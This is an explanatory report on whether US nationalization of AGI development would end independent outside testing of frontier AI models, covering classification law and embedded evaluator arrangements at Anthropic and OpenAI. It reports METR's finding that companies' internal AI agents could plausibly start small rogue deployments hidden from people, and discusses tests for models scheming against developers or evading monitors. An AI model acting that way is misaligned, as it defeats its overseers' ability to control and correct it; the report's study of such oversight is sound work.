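# Would nationalizing AGI development end outside scrutiny of frontier AI models?

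## What nationalization could mean, and what outside scrutiny exists now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build it in the United States, and for several years some have let outside organisations test their frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not. Some writers on AI policy expect the government to take over this work. Nationalization here means a government taking ownership of AI developers, or controlling them so closely that the effect is the same. If that happened, could anyone outside the project still test the models and publish what they found?

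The word "nationalization" combines three separate questions: who owns a project, how secret it is, and who may check it. Ownership does not determine secrecy. NASA is a government agency that publishes most of its science, while Lockheed Martin, a shareholder-owned company, builds secret aircraft. Classification is the legal system that limits government secrets to people with a need to know and a security clearance, which is the government's formal finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with such secrets. Under the executive order that has governed US classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. An AI company's trade secrets are therefore not classified, however closely the company guards them, but they could be if it did the same research under a government contract, even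 with no change of owner.

In this report, "official oversight" means checking by state bodies, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, which can examine a classified programme. "Outside scrutiny" means testing or review by people whom the developer neither employs nor commands, and who have some freedom to report what they find. A private company can refuse outside scrutiny without classifying anything.

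### Forms of state control

The mildest form of nationalization is rules on testing and security. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. A government could go further and require particular cybersecurity practices or reports on large training runs, but none of these measures would prevent nonprofits from testing models.

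Soft nationalization, a term from 2024, is government control that grows step by step through contracts, rules and security demands, without a change of owner. Milder steps could include reporting duties and permanent government liaisons inside the companies, modeled on the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Stronger ones could include government approval of training runs, government seats on company boards, and controls on what researchers may publish or whom they may work for. These steps would affect outside scrutiny very differently. A nonprofit evaluator could still work at a company that had a resident government inspector, but a rule that classified the company's research would shut the evaluator out or admit only its staff with clearances.

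The reasons to expect this path are mostly practical. Some developers are parts of companies worth more than a trillion dollars that have closely integrated AI research with the rest of their business, so buying or seizing that research would be slow and legally complicated. The government may also want control over only a few things, such as cyberweapons and access by China, and it can get that control without owning anything. But a government that had become seriously alarmed about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might disregard the legal and financial obstacles. The forecast therefore depends on how alarmed officials become, which nobody can predict from the current state of the industry.

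A joint venture under defence contracts would bind the companies more closely, though shareholders could keep their shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argues that only a state project can be secure, expects something like this by 2027 or 2028. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he calls it The Project and imagines AI companies, cloud providers and the government working together much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

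In the most extreme form, the government would own the developer outright and move its researchers into a classified facility, an arrangement usually compared to the Manhattan Project. A joint venture could be just as secret. Aschenbrenner expects the core research team to move to a secure site even if the companies remain nominally private, so outside testers might find it hard to tell the two forms apart.

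### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The US government has not nationalized any frontier developer. It came closest to forcing one to comply with its demands in early 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

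On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its restrictions. The label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise military systems, and it can shut a company out of defence work. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute.

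The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and direct how industry allocates materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used that power in an October 2023 order that required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act does not let the government take over a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. It is also unclear whether the Act lets the government order a company to redesign a product as well as deliver it, and forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have roughly amounted to ordering a redesign.

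So the Act is a strong tool of soft nationalization. But the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to shut out its testers. If anything, federal policy has leaned toward outside testing. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

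### What outsiders can do today

The best-known of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI systems could cause serious harm by acting on their own. Its first published tests, in March 2023, covered GPT-4 and an early Claude. METR takes no payment for its tests, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies supply model access and free usage. For most of the time since March 2023, METR tested individual models, usually close to their release.

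In May 2026, METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the AI they were using internally. Each company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The companies also answered questions about how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks embedded at Anthropic on a red-teaming exercise, which means attacking a system to find its weak points.

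METR investigated whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

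None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, and they saw a draft only a week before publication. This was an improvement over earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies could still redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any of them could also have withdrawn partway through without the public being told. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Still, it published its main finding, which was probably unwelcome to all four.

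#### Anthropic's terms

The next step was to put evaluators inside the companies. In the fullest sense, an embedded assessor works for an outside evaluator but is based inside a developer, with nearly the same access as the developer's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September 2026, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

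METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a first indication of how much redaction can remove. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this publication, a wider power than the October announcement described, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still share its top-level conclusions. The one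 that reached the news, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

On the same day, METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's ability to publish this suggests that it has some independence, but readers still had to take much of the larger assessment on trust.

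#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its review of OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can ask for more, though OpenAI decides what they get. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. That is a serious gap if a company's most capable models are unreleased. The unredacted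 findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not "employee-like".

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a larger role. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report that.

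METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed all four choices but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce's own description supports that criticism.

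### How much this scrutiny is worth

In a 2025 interview, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that its work with companies, done under nondisclosure agreements, had not been meaningful oversight. Since then, METR has examined unreleased models at four companies, published conclusions that those companies had no right to approve, and placed staff inside one of them. Evaluators can now usually tell readers when a redaction has weakened a report.

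Outside evaluations still depend on the companies' consent. No federal law requires a US developer to admit an outside evaluator. Gyges's main criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) is that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to the company, by standards that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has acknowledged having such ties and sharing a building with some AI company staff. The November disagreement shows that this closeness has not silenced METR, but it does not answer the criticism about authority. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

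Ajeya Cotra, who helped run METR's four-company exercise, doubts that auditors can do much more than this while the evidence stays private. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young that companies do not yet make the kind of standardized safety claims an auditor could confirm or refute. In another 2026 essay, she complained that evaluators must show in advance how each piece of information they want to make public bears on the risk of misaligned AI. METR could ask the four companies about dangers it already had in mind, but could not ask them to describe their training in detail so that it could look for others. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed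 the answers before METR received them, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to other researchers, it learned of considerations it had missed.

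## The case that state control would shut outsiders out

METR and Apollo Research now negotiate with AI companies over what they may see and publish. The fear is that nationalization would replace those negotiations with classification rules that let evaluators see and publish much less. Testers would need security clearances, and the government would review their reports before publication. Secrecy compartments would keep even cleared testers from seeing the whole project, and anyone who published without permission could go to prison. Outsiders would also have no public product to experiment with, and there might be no rival developer with the skill and motive to expose faults.

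This argument combines points from different writers. Barnes, METR's founder, was talking about secrecy at companies, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, was writing about a company that works in secret with a few officials, so applying their points to full nationalization is an inference. The legal consequences would follow from classification, not from ownership alone.

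### Who could get in

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which his successors have kept, sets the rules for national security secrets. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, described it as the governing order in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

Much information about frontier AI would fit the order's categories if the government owned or controlled it. Officials may classify scientific and technological matters that relate to national security, as well as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. But they must be able to describe the damage disclosure would do, and they may not classify basic research with no clear connection to national security. A test of whether a model can break into power grids would easily qualify, while a finding that a model flatters its users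 probably would not.

Besides a clearance, an evaluator would need a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The need to know is the hardest condition, and it means that someone in the executive branch has found that the person requires the information to perform or assist in an authorized government function. METR's staff could qualify if an agency hired them to test its models, as agencies already hire many private contractors. But METR would then be doing work the agency had approved, which might not include informing the public. Clearances also normally go only to US citizens, which would be a particular obstacle for Apollo Research, founded in London.

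The clearance rules would let the government choose its testers but would not exclude all outside experts. Companies also choose their testers, but an evaluator whom OpenAI turns away can still apply to Anthropic. If there were only one frontier project, an evaluator it refused would have no other to apply to.

Part of the government's own testing is already secret. In the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The companies still own those models and can invite METR to test them, but researchers without security clearances cannot check the government's measurements.

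### What they could publish

Cleared people's duty to submit their writing for review comes from the nondisclosure agreements they sign, not from the order. Under the standard agreement, anyone unsure whether a fact is classified must ask an official before disclosing it. Agreements for the most sensitive intelligence also require people to submit any related writing in advance. The courts enforce these agreements. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up the earnings from a book he had published without review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

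An evaluator's report would be especially vulnerable to classification, because officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy. METR's judgment about rogue deployments, for example, rested on many details of permissions, monitoring and model behaviour. A government reviewer could clear every detail and still block the judgment, whereas Anthropic was not allowed to block METR's top-level conclusions in November.

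The order does forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. But this safeguard depends on the official's motive, so it may not protect the findings that evaluators most want to publish. If a model had evaded its monitors, a report on the incident would embarrass the project and also describe a weakness that a foreign government could exploit. An official could honestly classify the report because of that weakness, even if they were also glad to avoid the embarrassment.

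Proving a suspected cover-up would be slow. People with authorized access may challenge a classification, and the order forbids retaliation against them. They can appeal to a panel of officials from several departments, whose decisions only the president can overturn. But this procedure excludes documents that a cleared person must submit for prepublication review, so an evaluator could not use it to get a blocked report released. Members of the public can request declassification and appeal to the same panel. In August 2026 ISOO, the oversight office, said that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting there, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. AI is changing so fast that an evaluator's finding could be obsolete before the panel considered it. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that agencies may withhold properly classified records,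 so freedom of information requests would not help either.

### Compartments and criminal penalties

A tester with a clearance could still be kept out of parts of the project. A few senior officials can create special access programmes for information under exceptional threat, with stricter entry rules than for other secrets at the same level. Under the order, they must keep these programmes to a minimum and the number of people in each reasonably small. In the most sensitive cases, an agency head can refuse entry to everyone in the oversight office except its director. A project would have a good argument for using such a programme if it were trying to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from foreign intelligence services.

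Compartmentalizing information would hamper safety testing because the dangers often depend on how the parts of a system work together. A tester who could examine a model but not the systems monitoring it could not judge whether the model could evade them. Cotra complained of a milder version of this problem at METR, where internal discussion was limited. Companies also compartmentalize their secrets, and Kokotajlo expects them to do so more as they approach AGI. But a company can change its access rules at any time, and METR can complain publicly if it refuses.

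Nationalization would also change the penalties for disclosure. An evaluator who breaks a company's nondisclosure agreement risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access. Someone who discloses government secrets can face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which provides for up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it. The Act has no exception for public-interest disclosures. It would not make every indiscretion a crime, and cleared staff could lawfully raise concerns with inspectors general and some members of Congress, though neither route ends with a published report. In an emergency that threatened lives, the head of the agency could share secrets with uncleared people, but an evaluator could not make that decision.

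### Without customers or competitors

When a company sells a model, anyone can look for faults in it. Barnes argued in her interview with 80,000 Hours that release is therefore a form of oversight, because outside experts can warn of problems and the company can withdraw the model. She was more worried about models that a company used internally and showed to nobody outside. A government project that served only the military and intelligence agencies would keep all of its models hidden in the same way.

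The events of 2026 showed that the government can restrict access to AI models without owning the companies that develop them. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, the government had Anthropic limit access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. It then asked OpenAI to confine the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. Mowshowitz, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, described the Commerce Department deciding who could use the world's most powerful model while the intelligence agencies fought it for control. In a discussion of the July forum post *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter thought that researchers who wanted access to a company's unreleased models might now need the government's approval as well as the company's.

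That post treated it as plausible, at perhaps 10%, that this would be the last generation of models that almost anyone could buy. So far the restrictions have been temporary. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and Anthropic's models returned too. Money is one reason to expect more releases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred companies chosen by the government. A joint venture that needed customers would face the same pressure, but a project funded by Congress would face much less of it.

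Competitors also provide scrutiny. The forum essay *Total research transparency would be nice* suggests that researchers at rival companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise, and the best incentives, to call out a developer's misconduct. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) that with a single project and no such rivals, fewer people would have both the technical skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. This would probably make it easier, for example, to hide a secret loyalty in a model, meaning a disposition to serve one person or faction.

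Hadshar and Davidson accepted that a government could design a single project with checks and balances, and even require it to be open about its capabilities and risk analyses. But they worried that these checks, as matters of policy, would be "easier to go back on" than competition between companies. A firm with rivals has to keep satisfying its customers to survive, whereas a monopoly could break a promise to admit evaluators with few consequences. They had seen no plan that looked robust enough to prevent this.

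They held this view tentatively, calling their paper a rough research note and saying it was very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, though they conceded that power might also become quite concentrated with several projects. Their argument is about the number of projects, which nationalization would not necessarily reduce. If the government took control of three laboratories and let them compete, researchers at each could still criticize the others' work, though perhaps only in classified memos.

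### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

Barnes took her main examples of the abuse of secrecy from the Manhattan Project. She said its managers used compartmentalization and personnel rules to silence people with safety or ethical concerns, and she singled out the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, but he later criticized how the Army ran the project and the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

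The historical record supports her on Szilard. In 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, drafted an order to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused to sign it. Army agents then followed Szilard. In July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition went through Army channels and almost certainly did not reach Truman before Hiroshima. When Szilard wanted to publish it afterwards, the Army classified it. Still, he kept his place in the project's Chicago laboratory throughout the war. He also accepted some secrecy himself, and had kept his idea of the chain reaction quiet for years so that Germany would not exploit it.

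Her other example needs more qualification. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, some physicists had asked whether the heat might ignite the atmosphere. Barnes said there was basically no civilian oversight of this question because the project was so secret. But the physicists who studied it were mostly civilians, and so were Stimson and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the project from Washington. No one outside the project reviewed the question, however. Edward Teller had raised the danger in 1942, and calculations by Hans Bethe and others soon persuaded their colleagues, correctly, that it was negligible. A few insiders therefore decided a question that concerned everyone, but secrecy did not lead them to the wrong answer. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments about AGI to involve "fewer calculations and more speculation",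 which would make independent reviewers more valuable than they would have been in 1945.

Kokotajlo also says that officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress, partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding. It was in fact hidden from nearly all members. The Army concealed the spending in its general budget, and in 1943 Stimson persuaded Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, to leave the project alone. But in 1944 Stimson and other officials told a few House and Senate leaders about the bomb, and those leaders got the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

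Congress today has committees and staff with clearances, so a project could not easily repeat this. But an administration can still make oversight harder. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of any congressional request about their work for the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. Higham (2026) reported in *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* that contractors who disobey could lose their contracts. The order applies whether or not the information is classified, so it would affect an AI company that stayed private but worked for the Pentagon.

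### Kokotajlo's argument and his remedy

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), by Kokotajlo, gives the fullest account of why secrecy would be dangerous. Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected company leaders to stay silent for longer once AI could automate their research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors or a forced shutdown.

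A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and selected officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. For instance, if a powerful system already seemed to behave well, they might have to decide whether to spend heavily on retraining it so that people could monitor its thoughts. Kokotajlo doubted that the White House would admit many outside experts, because each could leak information. He thought the most likely result was a superhuman AI with goals its makers had not intended, which the people in charge wrongly believed to be safe.

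Kokotajlo expected the company to win the president's approval early, because a whistleblower might otherwise alarm the White House into closing the project. A president who already knew and approved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. This reasoning applies easily to nationalization, since the president would be responsible for the project from the start. But Kokotajlo's basic objection is that too few people would judge the safety evidence, and a state project that opened its evidence to thousands of scientists would answer that objection better than a private company that did not.

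His remedy begins with company leaders promising publicly not to train AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments and regulation would then make the promise hard to break:

- Once its models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, a company would publish the best results of its internal systems on every important measure of capability.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get access to every model still in use inside the company, in order to attack it and study its alignment. They would send it queries through a heavily monitored interface, so they would never hold the weights.
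- The company would publish and keep updating a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and would invite comments.
- Its employees could criticize the safety case on social media without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimated that this openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and looking for misalignment. He admitted that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, and that the same small group would still make the decisions, though after hearing from more people. He was not confident in his diagnosis and was less confident in the policies. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay doubted that openness would disperse power at all, arguing that whoever sets the goals of a superintelligent AI holds the power, and that if a company tried to let the public decide, the government would probably take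 over. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's hopes about democracy, but it does not affect his claim that more reviewers would find more faults.

A classified project could not adopt the remedy as it stands, because ten thousand academics would not all have clearances or a need to know. Officials would have to leave the models' behaviour and the safety case unclassified while protecting the weights. The classification order would allow that, since it lets officials classify information but rarely requires them to.

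The AI Futures Project has since proposed a form of transparency better suited to a secure site. Its July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and would spread power across more companies and countries. One option in the *AI 2040 transparency plan* is to publish nearly all AI research, including algorithms and code, but keep the weights inside the data centres. Another, called filtered transparency, is to put researchers, their computers, and American and Chinese auditors inside a guarded boundary and release partially redacted reports. Such a site could be as closed as the one Aschenbrenner imagines for The Project, but some of the people inside would not answer to the US government.

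## The case that a government project could be secure and accountable

Aschenbrenner wants much of the secrecy that Barnes and Kokotajlo fear. He thinks private companies could not keep superintelligence from foreign spies, and that even if they could, no chief executive should control it. He argues this at length in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, but says little about who would check the project. Other writers have since proposed detailed checks, several modeled on bodies that already oversee secret government work.

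### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough for a government project. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. He expects China's Ministry of State Security to make stealing the weights its top priority, and he doubts that any private company could withstand it. In his view, companies would need help from the intelligence agencies and, eventually, government protection for their data centres. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

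Theft would also undo safety work, because a foreign laboratory could run the stolen model without its developer's precautions. A company with rivals close behind cannot easily delay a training run, whereas a single project with a secure lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner imagines officials debating a three-month delay because a model's alignment tests look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He compares such decisions to fighting a war and thinks regulation would be too slow for them.

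Aschenbrenner also warns that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful military weapon, a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government without the cooperation of employees, whom AI would have largely replaced. He would rather rely on the courts, the Constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, which have restrained government power for centuries. He says that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He probably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

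This is a good argument against trusting company boards, but nuclear command is an awkward model for government control of AGI. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, without approval from Congress or a court. Congress and the courts usually restrain a president after they learn what the executive branch has done, often months or years later. Aschenbrenner expects the critical period to last about a year and the work to take place in a secure facility, so Congress and the courts might learn about it too late.

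Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that he expects the government to take charge whether or not anyone wants it to. He is confident that the alternatives to a state project are worse, but not that the project would be competent. He expects a joint venture with companies as contractors, which would leave them with an unusually large role for a weapon of this kind, since private firms that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one. He wants Congress to fund the project and act as a check on it, and suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Allied countries that joined could provide another check. He leaves the rest of the design open, saying that almost nobody has worked on it, and does not mention third-party evaluators.

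### Is The Project inevitable?

One reply is that governments have rarely taken over technologies just because their armed forces needed them. In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's forecasts about AI but points out that electricity, steel, computing and the internet all became essential to war while remaining mostly private. The B-2 bomber needs electricity, but the government protects the bomber's secrets without controlling power stations. Tabarrok expects AI to be a similar raw input, which the military would combine with its own secret data and software. Evaluators could then keep testing general-purpose models, and only the military applications would be secret.

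The comparison is weaker if the model itself is the valuable secret. A commenter on Tabarrok's post argued that the software around a model is easy to reproduce, while training the model takes an enormous cluster of scarce chips. Stealing the weights would let an adversary skip training, much as stealing enriched uranium would let it skip enrichment. Tabarrok was writing about the models of 2024, which needed considerable extra software to do useful work. Stolen weights would be closer to a finished weapon if the model needed less of that software.

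Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought also deny that centralization is inevitable, and they question whether it would improve security as much as Aschenbrenner expects. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It could grow so large that it had more people and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies, or require them to pay for it. A RAND study found that without government assistance, companies might be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies need the government's help, but they could receive it without merging with each other or classifying their research.

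*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 forum essay, argues that Aschenbrenner's forecast helps bring about the race it describes. The essay draws on securitization theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when influential people persuade others that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. It also cites Nathan Sears's research on ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and the hole in the ozone layer, which found that great powers generally failed to deal with such threats when they put national survival ahead of humanity's. By the essay's count, Aschenbrenner's series mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The essay warns that his approach would limit open questioning and threaten ordinary safety work, including evaluations.

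Word counts are weak evidence, and one writer's influence on policy is hard to measure. Still, the idea spread quickly. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published his series, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. His forecast runs until 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. But even if the government does step in, he gives little reason to think it could do so only through one merged, secret project.

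### Public ownership as democratic control

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants nationalization for a different reason. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls it "a sovereignty question" because a handful of unelected billionaires control a technology he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He complains that most people cannot see inside the companies, so they cannot tell whether researchers' warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to inflate share prices. He would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensating their owners.

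In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published a year earlier in his newsletter, Forever Wars, Ackerman conceded that the Act might not permit outright nationalization. He suggested that Congress restore the Act's lapsed requisition power. He also hoped that judges would hesitate to intervene when the government invoked national security, as they often had during the War on Terror. But judges who deferred to the government when it seized the companies would probably also defer when it classified their research, so the public might own the companies but know less about them than it does now.

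Some on the left distinguish public ownership of AI from public control. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), a response to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to put half of the largest AI firms into public ownership, argues that elites could keep control of a publicly owned industry. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Such a laboratory could be as open as the Energy Department's Argonne, which publishes most of its science, or as closed as the department's Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons.

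### Proposals for checks inside the project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, spent a year investigating how a national project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they agree with Aschenbrenner about espionage and say that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, so readers cannot check it.

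They are more worried than Aschenbrenner about what officials might do with superintelligence. A political appointee serving for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history, and advanced AI might learn to manipulate its overseers. They want checks set up before the project needs them, including a way to halt development after a serious security breach or if oversight is failing. Their most practical recommendation is that overseers talk directly and constantly with technical researchers. They say some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear, and a project's leaders could do the same. They would also require researchers to report problems, and would protect those who did.

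The government would supervise the project while companies did most of the technical work. Harris and Harris say the project would also need organizations that specialize in auditing and evaluating AI, so METR or Apollo Research might have a role. They would let some data-centre workers undergo private background checks instead of slow government clearances. They acknowledge that security would keep the group in charge small, and that checks on the group would slow it down.

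In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers a more complete design but takes no position on whether centralization is desirable. Its main feature is a civilian board of technical experts that could stop the project, a power Congress would have to grant by law. Technical teams would present a safety case to the board at four kinds of checkpoint: before and after a model's initial training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model received more access to data, computers or other systems. The teams could continue only if a supermajority approved.

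If the teams could not show that a model was safe, they would have to wait. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that to happen, because researchers do not yet know how to make complete safety cases for models much more advanced than today's. A single national project could wait without falling behind an American competitor, though fear of China might still push the board to accept weak evidence.

Other safeguards would operate below the board:

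- Any technical employee who suspected imminent danger could have a training run halted, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- An employee with a technical objection could take it to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command. Someone else could present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee could appeal.
- A risk-monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
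- A special inspector general could examine whether the project's safety methods worked. Congress created similar posts to watch over the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the bank bailout of 2008.

The board and the special inspector general would be the most independent parts of the oversight system. If Congress followed the nuclear model that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, the president would nominate board members and the Senate would confirm them. The risk monitors would work for the project, and so would the dissent panel if its members came from the project's auditors. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR as one organization that could supply board members, and suggests recruiting the inspector general's staff from a similar pool. These recruits would have far more power over the project than METR has at Anthropic, but they would be government officials, and METR itself would gain no right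 to test models or publish findings.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design would provide strong official oversight but very little outside scrutiny, because the public would learn much less than the overseers. She notes that the Defense Department's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and that the department must release those reports within 60 days, minus anything that would threaten national security. But she does not propose that the board publish its decisions or the safety cases behind them.

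### The nuclear safety board's record

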